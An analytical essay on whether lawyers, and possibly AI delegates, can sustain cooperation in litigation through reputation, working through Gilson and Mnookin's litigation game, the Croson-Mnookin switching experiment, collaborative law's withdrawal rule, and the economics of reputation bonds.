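# Can AI Representatives with Reputations Sustain Cooperation That Their Clients Could Not?

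## Why opposing parties in a lawsuit fail to cooperate

Each side in a legal dispute, the principal, usually hires a representative, typically a lawyer, to argue, bargain and exchange documents on its behalf. Scholars disagree about whether this calms disputes or inflames them. In *Disputing Through Agents* (1994), the law professors Gilson and Mnookin argued that lawyers can cooperate where their clients could not, because lawyers meet one another again and have reputations to lose. A year earlier, the economists Orley Ashenfelter and David Bloom had concluded from arbitration records that hiring a lawyer can itself be wasteful. AI systems have begun to bargain for people and companies, but it is an open question whether an AI representative could have the kind of reputation Gilson and Mnookin described, and whether that reputation would keep two hostile parties cooperating.

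In a hypothetical dispute, a restaurant owner refuses to pay a contractor for a new kitchen because the ventilation fails. The contractor has an email in which its own engineer warned that the fan was too small, and the owner's phone has a message asking for the cheaper fan. If both sides disclose these documents, they can probably split the loss and go back to work. But each fears that the other will withhold its document, so both withhold their own and pay lawyers to search for the other's evidence. They will almost certainly never sue each other again, so neither expects hiding evidence now to hurt it later. If each side instead gave the case to an AI delegate, a system that represents its client with some freedom to choose its moves, and the two delegates were going to face each other in many other people's disputes, would that prospect make them disclose in this one?

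At the end of 2026, AI delegates mostly trade. PYMNTS's *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can’t* (2026) reports that they negotiate supplier contracts. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes an experiment in which agents for 69 of the company's employees struck 186 deals over real belongings, for just over $4,000 in all, without seeking their owners' approval while bargaining. The employees were colleagues trading items such as snowboards and ping-pong balls, and Anthropic had not tried to make the market adversarial. Disputes are harder. Colliander (2026), in *AI ska förhandla din lön*, relays a Financial Times report from October that Anthropic is asking law firms how an agent can be loyal to its client without treating the other side unfairly, in matters from customer-service disputes to pay. Law360's *How AI Became The 'Backseat Driver' In Settlement Talks* reports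 that some attorneys say AI prolongs lawsuits and makes them harder to settle, because clients who consult it come away with unrealistic expectations and second-guess their counsel. Those clients used AI as an adviser, and a human lawyer still did the bargaining.

### The litigation game

Gilson and Mnookin model a lawsuit as a single exchange of envelopes. Able and Baker dispute the division of $100, at first without lawyers. Each has information the other lacks, some of which helps its own case and some of which hurts it. Before the judge decides, both parties simultaneously hand an envelope to the judge and to each other, so neither can wait to see what the other discloses. A party cooperates by including everything material and defects by hiding the unfavourable part. If a party defects, its opponent must spend $15 to force some of the hidden information into the open, though never all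 of it.

If both parties disclose, neither spends anything and the judge awards each $50. If both hide, each spends $15 prying facts out of the other. The judge then knows less about them, but Gilson and Mnookin assume that she still divides the money evenly, so each keeps $35. If Able hides while Baker discloses, the judge sees all of Baker's bad facts but only some of Able's, and awards Able $70 and Baker $30. Baker has spent $15 prying and ends with $15. Able has spent nothing, because Baker volunteered everything, and keeps the full $70.

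| | Baker discloses | Baker hides |
|---|---|---|
| **Able discloses** | Able 50, Baker 50 | Able 15, Baker 70 |
| **Able hides** | Able 70, Baker 15 | Able 35, Baker 35 |

Able gets $20 more by hiding than by disclosing, whatever Baker does, so hiding is what game theorists call a dominant strategy. If Baker discloses, Able gets $70 by hiding and $50 by disclosing. If Baker hides, Able gets $35 by hiding and $15 by disclosing. Baker faces the same numbers and hides as well. They end up with $35 each instead of $50 each because they spend a total of $30 on prying. This game is a prisoner's dilemma because each side does better by defecting, whatever the other does, yet both do worse than if both had cooperated.

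Talking beforehand does not change this. If Baker promises to disclose and Able believes the promise, Able still gains $20 by hiding. Even a party with no wish to exploit anyone will hide if it expects the other to, because it then ends up with $35 instead of $15.

The dollar amounts are invented, and Gilson and Mnookin offer the game as a heuristic. Their conclusion depends on the order of the payoffs, in which a party does best by defecting alone, next best when both cooperate, worse when both defect, and worst by cooperating alone. That order is plausible for many lawsuits. Two parties who cooperate spend less on the case, and they can sometimes find a settlement that no judge could impose, such as handing over a property that the plaintiff values more than the defendant does. The game's focus on disclosure also has some support. In a survey for the federal courts of the Seventh Circuit,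 in the American Midwest, about 94% of the lawyers who saw a civility problem in litigation said it arose mainly in discovery, the stage at which parties demand information from each other.

### Why a contract or a judge often cannot help

Litigants could remedy this with a binding contract. If a court would fine a party more than $20 for hiding something, nobody in the game would hide anything. Some agreements are easy to write and enforce, such as a cap on the number of depositions (the sworn questioning of witnesses before trial) or a timetable for documents, because breaches are easy to detect. An agreement to "disclose all material information" is much harder to write and enforce. In a complicated case, the parties cannot list in advance everything that will turn out to be material, and if one of them holds something back, a court has to establish that it did so.

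Gilson and Mnookin borrow a distinction from the economist David Kreps. Conduct is observable if the party it harms knows with confidence that it happened, and verifiable if that party can also prove it to a court or some other enforcer. Enforcing a contract requires verifiable conduct, but much of what litigants do to each other is only observable. In the kitchen dispute, the owner's lawyer might notice that the contractor's engineer commented by email on every drawing except the ventilation plan, and conclude that a message is missing. The contractor says there was none. The lawyer may be quite sure there was one but unable to prove it to a judge.

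Even a judge who wants to help has trouble telling whether a demand for documents is too burdensome. If one party objects to the demand, she would need to see the documents to check the objection, and by then that party would have done all the work it was trying to avoid. Otherwise she must rely on the parties' own accounts, when the objecting party has reason to exaggerate the burden and the other has reason to play it down. John Setear made this argument in 1989. In the same year, the federal judge Frank Easterbrook wrote of abusive discovery that "we cannot detect what we cannot define".

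General rules of procedure have the same problem, because a rule against burdensome discovery is no easier to apply than a contract with the same wording. From December 1993, an amended federal rule required American litigants to hand over certain relevant documents without being asked. Justice Antonin Scalia had dissented, predicting that parties would litigate over what was "relevant". His prediction concerned one rule and does not show that disclosure duties always fail. Judges can still punish blatant abuses, such as shredding a file, but the dilemma remains for the large range of conduct that falls short of that.

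A related difficulty arises between a principal and the AI system it delegates work to. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *Intelligent AI Delegation*, a framework from Google DeepMind, note that a principal can delegate a mathematical proof without trusting the delegate, because checking the result is enough. Open-ended research requires either a trusted delegate or expensive oversight. Conducting a lawsuit cooperatively seems much more like open-ended research than like proving a theorem.

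Reputation can work where contracts cannot, because lawyers only need to observe cheating, not prove it in court. A lawyer who knows that an opponent cheated can refuse to trust that opponent again and warn colleagues.

### Repetition, and what a last round does to it

Each request for documents, each deposition and each motion in a lawsuit is an encounter in which a party can be open or obstructive. Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa showed in 1957 that the threat of retaliation in later encounters does not make rational players cooperate in earlier ones if they know how many rounds there will be. Suppose there are ten. In the tenth, neither party has any future treatment to protect, so both defect, as in the single game. Both can foresee this in the ninth, and since nothing they do there will change the tenth, they defect in the ninth too. The same reasoning applies to the eighth, and so on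 back to the first. Game theorists call this backward induction.

Things change if the players never know which round is the last. Suppose that after every round there is some probability, *w*, that the same two parties will play again, and that each follows a simple rule: cooperate until the other defects, then defect for ever. A party that defects today takes 70 where it would have had 50, a gain of 20. In every later round it gets 35 where it would have had 50, a loss of 15. Defection therefore fails to pay if the party expects at least 20/15, or one and a third, further rounds. The expected number of further rounds is *w*/(1 − *w*), so the condition is

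*w*/(1 − *w*) ≥ (70 − 50)/(50 − 35), which rearranges to *w* ≥ (70 − 50)/(70 − 35) = 20/35 ≈ 0.57.

Gilson and Mnookin state this condition only in words, as a requirement that the chance of another round be high enough given the payoffs. With their payoffs, the minimum is about 0.57. The minimum is the same against tit-for-tat, the strategy that won Robert Axelrod's computer tournaments by cooperating first and then copying the opponent's previous move. A party that defects once against tit-for-tat and then returns to cooperating gets 70 and then 15, instead of 50 and 50. It gains 20 now and loses 35 in the next round, if there is one, so it breaks even when the chance of another round is 20/35, or about 0.57.

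If a lone defector got 90 instead of 70, the threshold would rise to 40/55, or about 0.73. It also rises if the parties care less about later money. If a dollar in the next dispute is worth only 90 cents today, the required probability rises from 0.57 to about 0.63. A probability above the threshold makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it. Two parties who each expect the other to defect in every round will both keep defecting, however often they meet, because neither can do better by switching to cooperation alone.

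The many small encounters within a lawsuit could, in theory, supply the repetition that supports cooperation. Kreps and colleagues showed in 1982 that rational players may cooperate even in a game of known length, if the game is long enough and each believes that a few people in the population always cooperate. Gilson and Mnookin doubt that one lawsuit satisfies conditions like these. The amount in dispute stays roughly fixed, so dividing the case into more encounters adds little to what a party stands to lose later. Litigants can also tell fairly well when the end is near. Retaliation also requires each party to know after every round what the other did, but in litigation, whether a move was cooperative is often a matter of degree. For example, when one side objects to a request, the other has to decide whether the objection was fair. These problems don't rule out cooperation within a lawsuit,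 but they make a game played only once the better guide to how two strangers will behave.

The restaurant owner and the contractor are far below 0.57. Two companies that sue each other every year might be above it. Most clients don't face each other that often, but their lawyers may. Two litigators who practise in the same specialty in the same city can expect to oppose each other again, and each client can see whom the other has hired before the fighting begins. Gilson and Mnookin's remedy starts from these facts. The 0.57 figure can't be applied directly to the lawyers, though, because it comes from the clients' winnings, and what a lawyer stands to gain or lose by defecting is mostly future work.

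### Disputes in which one side gains from the fight

All of this assumes that both parties would be better off if both cooperated, which is not true in some disputes. When a divorcing couple splits $2,000 in a bank account, every dollar more for one is a dollar less for the other, so they gain nothing by cooperating unless they can save on fees or find something else to trade. In other disputes, cooperation is easier than in a prisoner's dilemma. If a party in the litigation game got only 45 by hiding while the other disclosed, each would want to disclose as long as it expected the other to, and a credible assurance that the other would disclose would be enough.

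The assumption that the judge divides the money evenly when both parties hide also matters. A party with much worse secrets than its opponent may do better when the judge sees little of what either side is hiding. If mutual hiding gave that party $70 and its opponent $30, it would keep $55 after its $15 of costs. It would then prefer mutual hiding to mutual disclosure, which would give it only $50.

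Gilson and Mnookin take their main example from William Nelson's study of contract litigation in New York. During the 1970s a defendant who lost such a case owed interest on the award, from the date of the damage to the date of the judgment, at a statutory rate of no more than 6%. Market rates were 10.5% at the end of 1974 and 21.5% at the end of 1980, so a debtor who held on to the money until judgment gained at least 4.5 percentage points a year at the 1974 rates and 15.5 at the 1980 rates. In the litigation game, where $100 is owed and a fight costs $15, one year's delay at the 1980 rates earned the debtor $15.50, which more than covered the cost of the fight. At the 1974 rates, the delay would have had to last more than three years to cover it.

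Such a debtor does best when both sides fight, because the creditor's own motions and demands add to the delay. In the repeated game, the threat of permanent retaliation deters defection because a party would rather have 50 from cooperation than 35 from mutual defection. This debtor prefers mutual defection, so the threat doesn't deter it, however likely the two sides are to meet again. Even a lawyer with a spotless reputation for cooperation can't help, because the debtor gains nothing from cooperating.

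It is uncertain how much of the period's litigation was of this kind. Contract cases filed in the federal courts averaged about 14,000 a year through the 1960s and had passed 47,000 a year by 1986. In the federal court for Manhattan, they rose from an average of 391 a year in the 1960s to 1,272 a year between 1973 and 1979. Gilson and Mnookin attribute only some of the growth to suits without gains from cooperation. The timing does not support a stronger claim, since interest rates were already falling in the 1980s while the national figure was still far above its old level. Where delay is the motive, the remedy is to change the payoffs. Some American jurisdictions now charge interest at market rates in certain disputes before judgment, and federal tax law similarly adjusts the rate on late payments, so a debtor earns little by waiting.

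Interest rules do not deter a party that sues to hurt the other side. Gilson and Mnookin mention companies that go to court to delay a hostile takeover, and technology firms that bring trade-secret claims against former employees, hoping the uncertainty will scare off investors in the new venture. Because such a plaintiff wants the suit to be costly for the defendant, it will hire a gladiator, Gilson and Mnookin's term for a lawyer known for fighting, even if it is certain that the defendant will then hire one too.

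## Choosing a cooperative representative before the dispute starts

Gilson and Mnookin's remedy helps only clients who both prefer cooperating to fighting but cannot trust each other to cooperate. It adds a stage before the lawsuit, the pre-litigation game, in which each client hires a lawyer to play the litigation game. Some lawyers are gladiators, while others are cooperators, who have a reputation for open dealing and will disclose everything material once hired. Gilson and Mnookin at first assume that a cooperator lives up to that reputation even when her client wants her to cheat.

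### How the pre-litigation game works

The game rests on three assumptions. Clients reveal whom they have hired before the lawyers exchange any documents. A client who has hired a cooperator and learns that the other side has hired a gladiator can replace the cooperator free of charge. Once the exchange begins, neither client can change lawyers.

Suppose Able hires a cooperator. If Baker has hired one too, both lawyers disclose and each client gets $50. If Baker has hired a gladiator, Able replaces his cooperator with a gladiator, both lawyers hide what they can, and each client gets $35. If Able hires a gladiator at the start, he gets $35 whatever Baker does, because Baker will not keep a cooperator against a gladiator.

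| | Baker first hires a cooperator | Baker first hires a gladiator |
|---|---|---|
| **Able first hires a cooperator** | Able 50, Baker 50 | Able 35, Baker 35 |
| **Able first hires a gladiator** | Able 35, Baker 35 | Able 35, Baker 35 |

The $70 and $15 payoffs can no longer occur, because a cooperator never faces a gladiator. Hiring a cooperator is now weakly dominant, meaning it never leaves Able worse off than hiring a gladiator and sometimes leaves him better off.

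Both clients hiring gladiators is still an equilibrium, meaning that neither can gain by changing lawyers alone. If Baker hires a gladiator, Able gets $35 whichever type of lawyer he hires, so he has no reason to try a cooperator. Game theorists usually discount an equilibrium like this, because Able would hire a cooperator if he saw even a tiny chance that Baker would do the same.

That argument holds only if the replacement is free. If it costs Able $1, he loses $1 each time he tries a cooperator and meets a gladiator. Trying one is then worthwhile only if he puts the chance that Baker will hire a cooperator above 1/16, or about 6%. At a cost of $5 the chance must exceed 25%, and at a cost of *s* dollars it must exceed *s*/(15 + *s*). If both clients put the chance below that threshold, both will hire gladiators, which is the best choice for each given what the other does.

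Gilson and Mnookin think the first two assumptions fit ordinary lawsuits fairly well. The plaintiff's lawyer puts her name on the complaint, and the defendant needs a lawyer even to ask for more time to answer it. Neither client has spent much on a lawyer by then, so switching lawyers is cheap.

Thomas Schelling, an economist who studied commitment, pointed out a weakness to Gilson and Mnookin. Many clients cannot tell a cooperator from a gladiator and have to ask their own lawyer what kind of opponent they face. A cooperator loses the work if she truthfully reports a gladiator, but she can keep it by lying, which leaves the client with $15 instead of $35. Gilson and Mnookin reply that a lawyer who did this would lose the reputation that lets her charge a premium, because even clients may recognise such a bad result. I expect the restaurant owner would find that hard, though, since a poor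 award could also mean that he had a poor case.

### Croson and Mnookin's experiment

Croson and Mnookin (1997), in *Does Disputing Through Agents Enhance Cooperation?*, tried the extra stage with students at Harvard Law School. Each student chose an agent to play ten rounds of a prisoner's dilemma against another student's agent. One kind of agent always cooperated, another always defected, and a third played a mix of the two moves that the student had written down beforehand. No agent could react to its opponent's moves. Over the ten rounds, two agents that always cooperated earned their students $5 each, and two that always defected earned theirs $3 each. When one that always defected faced one that always cooperated, the defector's student earned $7 and the cooperator's student earned $1.

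Forty students had to keep the agent they first chose. Another 46 had an extra stage, in which anyone who had picked the steady cooperator but was matched with a different kind of opponent could choose again. The steady cooperator was picked by 17.5% of the first group and 76.1% of the second. Croson and Mnookin also report that 39.0% of moves were cooperative in the first group, compared with 80.4% in the second.

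The 80.4% is based on the agents that students chose first. The 35 steady cooperators account for 350 of the group's 460 moves, and 80.4% of 460 is 370, so the five students with mixed agents must have supplied the other 20. But nine of the 35 students then met a different kind of agent, and all nine gave up their steady cooperator, which removed 90 cooperative moves. Six switched to the steady defector. The other three wrote mixed agents with five, four and six cooperative moves, which added back 15. That leaves 295 cooperative moves out of 460, or about 64%.

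| | No switching stage (40 students) | Switching stage (46 students) |
|---|---|---|
| Picked the steady cooperator at first | 7 (17.5%) | 35 (76.1%) |
| Still had it when play began | 7 (17.5%) | 26 (56.5%) |
| Cooperative moves, by first choices | 39.0% | 80.4% |
| Cooperative moves, after switching | 39.0% | 64.1% |
| Average earnings, worked out from the moves | $3.78 | $4.28 |

The effect is still large, at 25 percentage points instead of 41, but it is more modest in money. With these payoffs, each cooperative move costs the student who makes it 20 cents and gives the opponent 40, so average earnings are $3 plus $2 times the share of cooperative moves. The switching stage raised average earnings by about 50 cents a student, from $3.78. The baseline cooperation rate looks ordinary, since L. G. Morehous found 42% cooperation in 1966 in a ten-round game whose players could react to each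 other.

### Lambert's objection

The nine switches illustrate an objection from Brian Lambert that Croson and Mnookin report. The right to switch protects cooperators by letting them stop cooperating, so it reduces cooperation for any given set of first choices.

Suppose a share *p* of clients hire cooperators and chance decides who faces whom. Without a right to switch, a share *p* of clients have cooperators throughout, though some of those cooperators face gladiators. With the right, a client keeps a cooperator only if the other side has one too, which happens for a share *p*² of clients. If *p* is 60%, then 36% of the pairs have two cooperators, 48% have one of each and 16% have two gladiators. After everyone in a mixed pair switches, 36% of clients have cooperators where 60% had them before. (Croson and Mnookin use the same example of three clients in five, but the percentages they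 print, 11, 54 and 35, fit three in eight.)

In the litigation game, a client's average payoff is $35 plus $15 times the share of clients who cooperate, so the switches in this example lower the average from $44.00 to $40.40. In each mixed pair, the payoff of the client with the gladiator drops from $70 to $35, while that of the client with the cooperator rises from $15 to $35. Making gladiators less profitable should persuade more clients to hire cooperators in the first place, and the scheme succeeds only if enough of them do.

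By the same arithmetic, if a share *p* of clients would hire cooperators without the right to switch, the share who do so with it must exceed the square root of *p* for the right to help. Leaving the mixed agents aside, the share of Harvard students hiring cooperators had to rise from 17.5% to more than 42%, and it rose to 76%. Squaring 76% predicts that about 58% of students would end with steady cooperators, close to the 57% who did. Lambert's objection doesn't overturn the result, but it would matter more in a population that was already fairly cooperative. Where 80% of clients already hire cooperators, a right to switch does harm unless it raises that share above 89%.

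### The same stage without representatives

Both groups of Harvard students acted through agents, so the experiment measures the effect of the right to switch, not whether representatives help. *Cooperation among Behaviorally Heterogeneous Players in Social Dilemma* (Huang, Masuda and colleagues, 2016) tested a similar switching stage without representatives. Students at Osaka University played in groups of three, with new partners drawn at random for each of 15 rounds. Each could keep 1,000 units or contribute them, and every unit contributed paid 0.7 units to each member of the group. Each player therefore ended with 2,100 units if all three contributed and 1,000 if nobody did. If only some members contributed, those who had were told and could withdraw their contributions.

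In the first round, 44.4% of these students ended up contributing, compared with 19.0% of students who played without the second stage. Over all 15 rounds, all three members contributed in 268 of 315 groups with the second stage and in 9 of 210 without it. The first-round figures are the fairer comparison with the Harvard students, who played only once. Cooperation across the rounds was 65%, rather than 86.6%, among other students who had to write down in advance what they would do if their group split.

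By Lambert's arithmetic, cooperation is harder to sustain with three parties, because each will keep cooperating only if all of them do. In the first four rounds, 82% of the students offered to contribute. The cube of 82% is about 55%, close to the share of groups that were unanimous (47 of 84, or 56%).

The Osaka students needed no representative because the laboratory's rules made their final choice binding. No software binds a restaurant owner who promises to disclose, and Gilson and Mnookin give that job to the lawyer. Each side can learn from the switching stage when it is safe to commit, but it needs the representative to make the commitment binding.

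Huang and colleagues also found a hazard in being too cooperative. When two members of a group had offered to contribute and the third had not, 21% of the contributors stayed in anyway, and many of these said they had expected the other contributor to stay too. In their model, the more such players a group has, the less likely it is that everyone cooperates at the start, because a selfish player who expects others to stay will try to exploit them. The litigation game has the same hazard. If Baker thinks there is a chance *r* that Able will keep his cooperator even against a gladiator, her expected payoff from hiring a gladiator is 70*r* + 35(1 − *r*), which is more than $50 once *r* exceeds 3/7, or about 43%.

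None of the nine Harvard students stayed, which kept that temptation small. A client who leaves an AI delegate unattended might stay by default, because he won't use his right to switch if he never checks what kind of delegate the other side has. An opponent who guesses this has good reason to send a gladiator.

### What fixed agents leave out

The Harvard agents were lists of moves. They had no fees to earn and no other clients to please, and nobody could talk them into defecting halfway through. The students also knew for certain what each kind of agent would do. Russell Korobkin, in a comment that Croson and Mnookin report, doubted that real litigants understand the consequences of their choice of lawyer. Croson and Mnookin acknowledge that they tested what follows if the assumptions of the pre-litigation game hold, and left the realism of those assumptions to others.

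So the experiment is good evidence that people will choose a trustworthy cooperator when they risk nothing by trying, but it gives no evidence that a cooperator can be trustworthy. It also rests on the assumption that nobody can change agents once play begins, which is its most doubtful assumption when applied to AI delegates.

### Replacing a representative in mid-case

Gilson and Mnookin concede that their third assumption looks false, since a client may dismiss a lawyer at any time. They argue that the cost of dismissing a lawyer deters clients much as a prohibition would. A litigator spends months learning the facts of a case at the client's expense, and a client who fires her loses that investment.

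In the litigation game, once both sides have committed to cooperators, Able gains $20 by switching to a gladiator before the envelopes change hands, so the replacement must cost him more than $20. The pre-litigation game thus needs a representative who is cheap to replace on the first day and expensive to replace soon afterwards. The danger of a switch is greatest just after the free period ends, when the client has spent little on the lawyer and can still collect nearly all the gains from defection. In the Harvard game, swapping a steady cooperator for a steady defector would have gained a student 20 cents per remaining round, which comes to $2.00 at the start and 20 cents before the last round. The cost of replacing a human lawyer, by contrast, rises over time as the file grows.

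Human lawyers offer a second protection, because a new lawyer has to introduce herself to the other side, which can then bring in a gladiator of its own.

AI delegates weaken both protections. Replacing a lawyer means losing her knowledge of the case, but a client can give a new AI delegate the whole file in seconds. He can also keep the same delegate and add a line to its instructions, and the other side will go on dealing with what looks like the same system. A client can try to change a human lawyer's instructions too, but she may refuse because she needs her reputation for her other cases.

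The same speed helps the side being cheated. If the contractor turns its delegate into a gladiator, the owner can do the same a moment after he notices, so the contractor gains only what it can take before then. It gains the full $20 if the parties disclose everything at once, but only $2 if they split the disclosure into ten equal exchanges and the owner notices after one. Splitting the disclosure does not solve the problem, however, because both sides know which exchange is the last. Neither can retaliate after that exchange, so both may cheat in it, which removes the reason to cooperate in the one before, and so on back to the first.

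### Collaborative law

Some divorce lawyers create a switching cost on purpose. In collaborative law, which the Minnesota lawyer Stu Webb devised around 1990, each spouse hires a lawyer for negotiation only. Everyone first agrees that both lawyers must withdraw if the talks end without a complete agreement. If either spouse then wants to go to court, both have to pay new lawyers to learn the case.

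The *Uniform Collaborative Law Act* (2009), by the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws, is a model statute for American states to adopt. Its introduction presents the withdrawal rule as an answer to the prisoner's dilemma, since each spouse can see that the other has made fighting expensive. The rule covers related disputes between the same parties and every lawyer in the same firm, so a client can't avoid it by switching to a colleague of their lawyer. The parties must volunteer relevant information and update it if it changes. What they say in the talks is generally inadmissible in court. Either party can end the process at any time without giving a reason.

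Disqualification has exceptions. A firm that represents poor clients free of charge can keep representing them if the parties agreed to this beforehand and the original lawyer takes no further part. Under the Michigan Legislature's *Disqualification of collaborative lawyer in associated law firm* (2014), which follows the model act, a collaborative lawyer may also seek an emergency order to protect a client's health or safety, but only until a successor takes over or the client is reasonably safe.

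Under this arrangement, the court does not have to decide who misbehaved. A judge may be unable to verify that one spouse hid a bank statement, but she can easily verify that the talks have failed and that a lawyer from those talks is now appearing in court.

The drawback is that leaving costs an honest spouse as much as a dishonest one. Suppose Able hides documents while Baker discloses, and Baker finds out. If she stays, she gets $15. If she leaves, she gets the $35 of an ordinary fight, minus the cost of a new lawyer. If a new lawyer costs $10, she leaves and gets $25. Able also gets $25, so he would have done better to disclose. If a new lawyer costs $25, she would get only $10 by leaving, so she stays and Able keeps his gains. A switching cost above $20 therefore protects a cheat from the only punishment available, and a poor client will reach that point sooner than a rich one.

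### Does the withdrawal rule work?

Most collaborative cases settle. *Recent Florida Collaborative Divorce Survey Data Provides Insights for Teams* (Cordover and Heller) reports that about 85% of the cases in a survey covering 2014 to 2024 ended in full agreement, and that 60% finished within six months. The total bill was between $20,000 and $75,000 in 63% of cases. *Statistics on Collaborative Divorce in Florida* (Adam, 2018) summarises an earlier survey by the International Academy of Collaborative Professionals, which gathered 933 reports from the United States and Canada and found full resolution in 86% of them.

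These figures are weak evidence about the effect of the withdrawal rule. The professionals who ran the cases filled in both surveys, and neither survey had a comparison group. Most lawsuits settle before trial anyway, as the former federal prosecutor Whitney North Seymour noted in 1992. Couples who choose collaborative law are also presumably more eager to settle than most. They are unusual in other ways too. In *An Empirical Analysis of Collaborative Practice*, a review of ten studies, Lande found that nearly all the clients were white, middle-aged, educated and affluent.

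Even a fair comparison with ordinary divorces would leave the cause uncertain, because couples under the withdrawal rule also get other help. Neutral financial experts took part in 92% of the Florida cases and neutral facilitators in 84%, and either could account for a high rate of agreement. Isolating the rule's effect would require comparing similar couples who had the same experts and the same duty to disclose, but only some of whom had lawyers who would have to withdraw if the case went to court. The Department of Justice Canada's *The Emerging Phenomenon of Collaborative Family Law (CFL)* (2005) called for more research on the rule's effect, possibly with a control group. The rule remains controversial, and Kim (2024), in *The Act for Collaborative Law*, wants every state to adopt the model act partly to answer critics of automatic disqualification.

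It seems that a withdrawal agreement is workable and that thousands of people have accepted one, but how much cooperation it adds is unknown.

### What a lock for AI delegates would need

Collaborative law suggests several features that a comparable lock for AI delegates would need, though these are inferences from the game and have not been tested.

The lock has to cover the delegate's underlying model, its instructions, the tools it can use and the documents it can see, because all of these affect its conduct and a client can change any of them. If the lock covered only the delegate's name, the contractor could keep its delegate and add an instruction to withhold the engineer's email. The lock also needs a counterpart to the model act's rule about law firms. A client barred from altering one delegate could start a second copy with the same file and different orders, so the restriction has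 to bind the client for the whole dispute, whichever system acts next.

Something other than lost knowledge has to deter clients from changing their delegates. Each client could leave a deposit with a neutral host that runs both delegates, and forfeit it by altering a delegate after the deadline. In the litigation game, the deposit would have to exceed $20. AI delegates have an advantage over divorce lawyers in this arrangement, because a change of model or instructions leaves a record on the host's computers. The host can therefore prove who made the change, whereas it is rarely possible to prove who hid a document. Only the client who made the change needs to pay, and the other can leave with their deposit, so the penalty can be high without trapping an honest party. A forfeited deposit should not go to the opponent, who would then profit from provoking a change.

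Clients also need to be able to shut down a delegate in an emergency, such as when it malfunctions, misstates their position or leaks confidential files, and no sensible client would accept a lock that prevented this. The Michigan exception suggests a compromise. The client could stop the delegate at once without penalty, but a substitute could not begin work until the other side had seen what it was and had the chance to replace its own delegate.

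That last step suggests that the lock could be much shorter. Suppose that before every exchange of documents each side declares its delegate, a cooperator facing a gladiator can switch, and neither side can then change anything until both sets of documents have arrived. The parties would replay the pre-litigation game at each exchange. Sending a cooperator would be weakly dominant every time, including the last, so cooperation would no longer unravel from the end. Clients could not hire new human lawyers for each batch of documents, but they could replace software delegates at trivial cost, and the lock might need to last only seconds.

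This version also requires that the other side can confirm that the delegate a client declares is the one that acts, and that the exchanges are balanced. For example, if the contractor hands over its engineer's email in the first exchange but the owner need not hand over its message about the cheaper fan until the fifth, the owner may prefer to fight from the second exchange onwards.

Even a perfect lock doesn't stop a client from withholding documents from its delegate. If the contractor leaves the engineer's email out of the files it uploads, a delegate with cooperative instructions will hand over an incomplete envelope, and the host's records will show no sign of defection. A client can also withhold documents from a lawyer, which is one reason the model act places the duty to disclose on the parties themselves. But a lawyer who works on a case for months may notice that the engineer commented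 on every drawing but one, and ask the client why. An AI delegate would have to do the same, and be willing to stop acting for a client who had no good answer.

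## What keeps a representative from betraying a reputation

The agents in the Harvard experiment could only play the moves on their lists, but a lawyer can change her mind. The contractor could ask its lawyer to leave the engineer's email out of the documents she hands over, and it would gain if she did. Gilson and Mnookin argue that she will refuse as long as her reputation for cooperation is worth more to her than anything the contractor can offer.

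### The premium and the bond

In the litigation game, a lawyer who can credibly promise cooperation is worth up to $15 more to her client than a gladiator, so the client should be willing to pay her a premium out of that gain. Lawyers will want to earn such a reputation, even if they must turn away clients who want a fight for years to come, because the premium will eventually repay them.

The premium also gives the lawyer something to lose. If other lawyers learn that she cheated, she can still practise, but she can no longer charge extra for being trustworthy. The future income she would lose is her reputation bond.

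Suppose she earns a premium *m* on every case, and after each case there is a probability *d* that she will have another, against any opponent. Her expected premiums are *md* from the next case, *md*² from the one after it, and so on, which add up to *md*/(1 − *d*). If a betrayal becomes known with probability *q*, and then costs her all of this, she will refuse any bribe smaller than

*q* × *m* × *d*/(1 − *d*).

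A bribe here is anything of value to her, such as a bonus or a promise of more work. With a premium of $5,000 per case and *d* = 0.9, she expects nine more cases and $45,000 in premiums. She refuses any bribe below $36,000 if a betrayal has an 80% chance of becoming known, but accepts one of just over $9,000 if the chance is 20%.

A client in the litigation game gains $20 for every $100 in dispute by hiding documents from a cooperative opponent, so it would pay up to $20,000 for a betrayal in a $100,000 case. The $36,000 bond protects disputes of up to $180,000, and the $9,000 bond protects those of up to $45,000. The lawyer is most likely to accept a bribe when a case is much bigger than usual, because her bond depends on the size of her usual cases.

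If all her cases are the same size, the premium is at most $15 per $100 in dispute and the bribe at most $20. Even if every betrayal became known, she must expect at least 20/15 further cases for future premiums to outweigh the largest bribe, so *d* must be at least 0.57. Clients who might meet again face the same threshold, but a lawyer reaches it more easily because all her future cases count, whoever is on the other side. She needs more than 0.57 in practice because her client won't hand over the whole $15. With a premium of $5 and an 80% chance of exposure, she must expect at least five more cases, so *d* must be at least 0.83.

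Her premium should count only what she earns beyond what she could make as an ordinary litigator. Gilson and Mnookin doubt that the extra fee would fully cover the profit a cooperative practice gives up. Law firms profit from assigning formal discovery and motions to junior lawyers, and cooperative cases involve less of both. If a lawyer charges $5,000 extra but loses $4,000 of that profit, her bond falls from $36,000 to $7,200. If she loses more than $5,000, she has no bond.

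Competition would also eliminate the premium if any lawyer could acquire a cooperative reputation overnight, because rivals would undercut one another until it disappeared. The premium lasts only if the reputation is slow or hard to earn, but that barrier can also keep out people who would have deserved the reputation. *The Reputation Trap* (Levine, 2021) models someone whose bad name drives customers away. Few people would find out if he improved, so he rationally doesn't try, although the same person with a good name would work hard to keep it. A former gladiator may be in this position, since clients who value cooperation avoid her.

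### Pressure from a large client

A client can also pressure a lawyer by threatening to take its business elsewhere. Suppose the client supplies a share *a* of her profit that she could not replace, premiums make up a share *p*, and a betrayal would be exposed with probability *q*. Refusing to betray costs her *a*, while betraying costs her *p* if she is exposed, so she refuses only if *a* is less than *qp*. A longer career doesn't help, because it increases both losses in proportion. If premiums are a quarter of her profit and the chance of exposure is 80%, she can resist a client that supplies less than 20% of her profit.

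Gilson and Mnookin illustrate the danger with two frauds. Equity Funding, an insurer that fabricated policies, supplied more than 40% of the revenue of the auditor that missed the fraud. The leasing company OPM reportedly supplied 60–70% of its law firm's revenue. By contrast, the accounting firm Peat Marwick's largest audit client supplied 0.5% of its revenue. If profit shares matched revenue shares and a betrayal had an 80% chance of being exposed, premiums would have to make up at least half of profit to keep Equity Funding's auditor from betraying its reputation, but only about 0.6% for Peat Marwick.

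These cases are weak evidence that dependence causes betrayal. Both are known because they became scandals, and no one has counted the equally dependent firms that behaved well. Equity Funding's auditor may have missed the fraud through incompetence rather than dependence. Still, a representative who depends on one client has a clear incentive to put that client ahead of its reputation. This is one reason Gilson and Mnookin expect more cooperation from divorce lawyers, who rarely depend on a single client.

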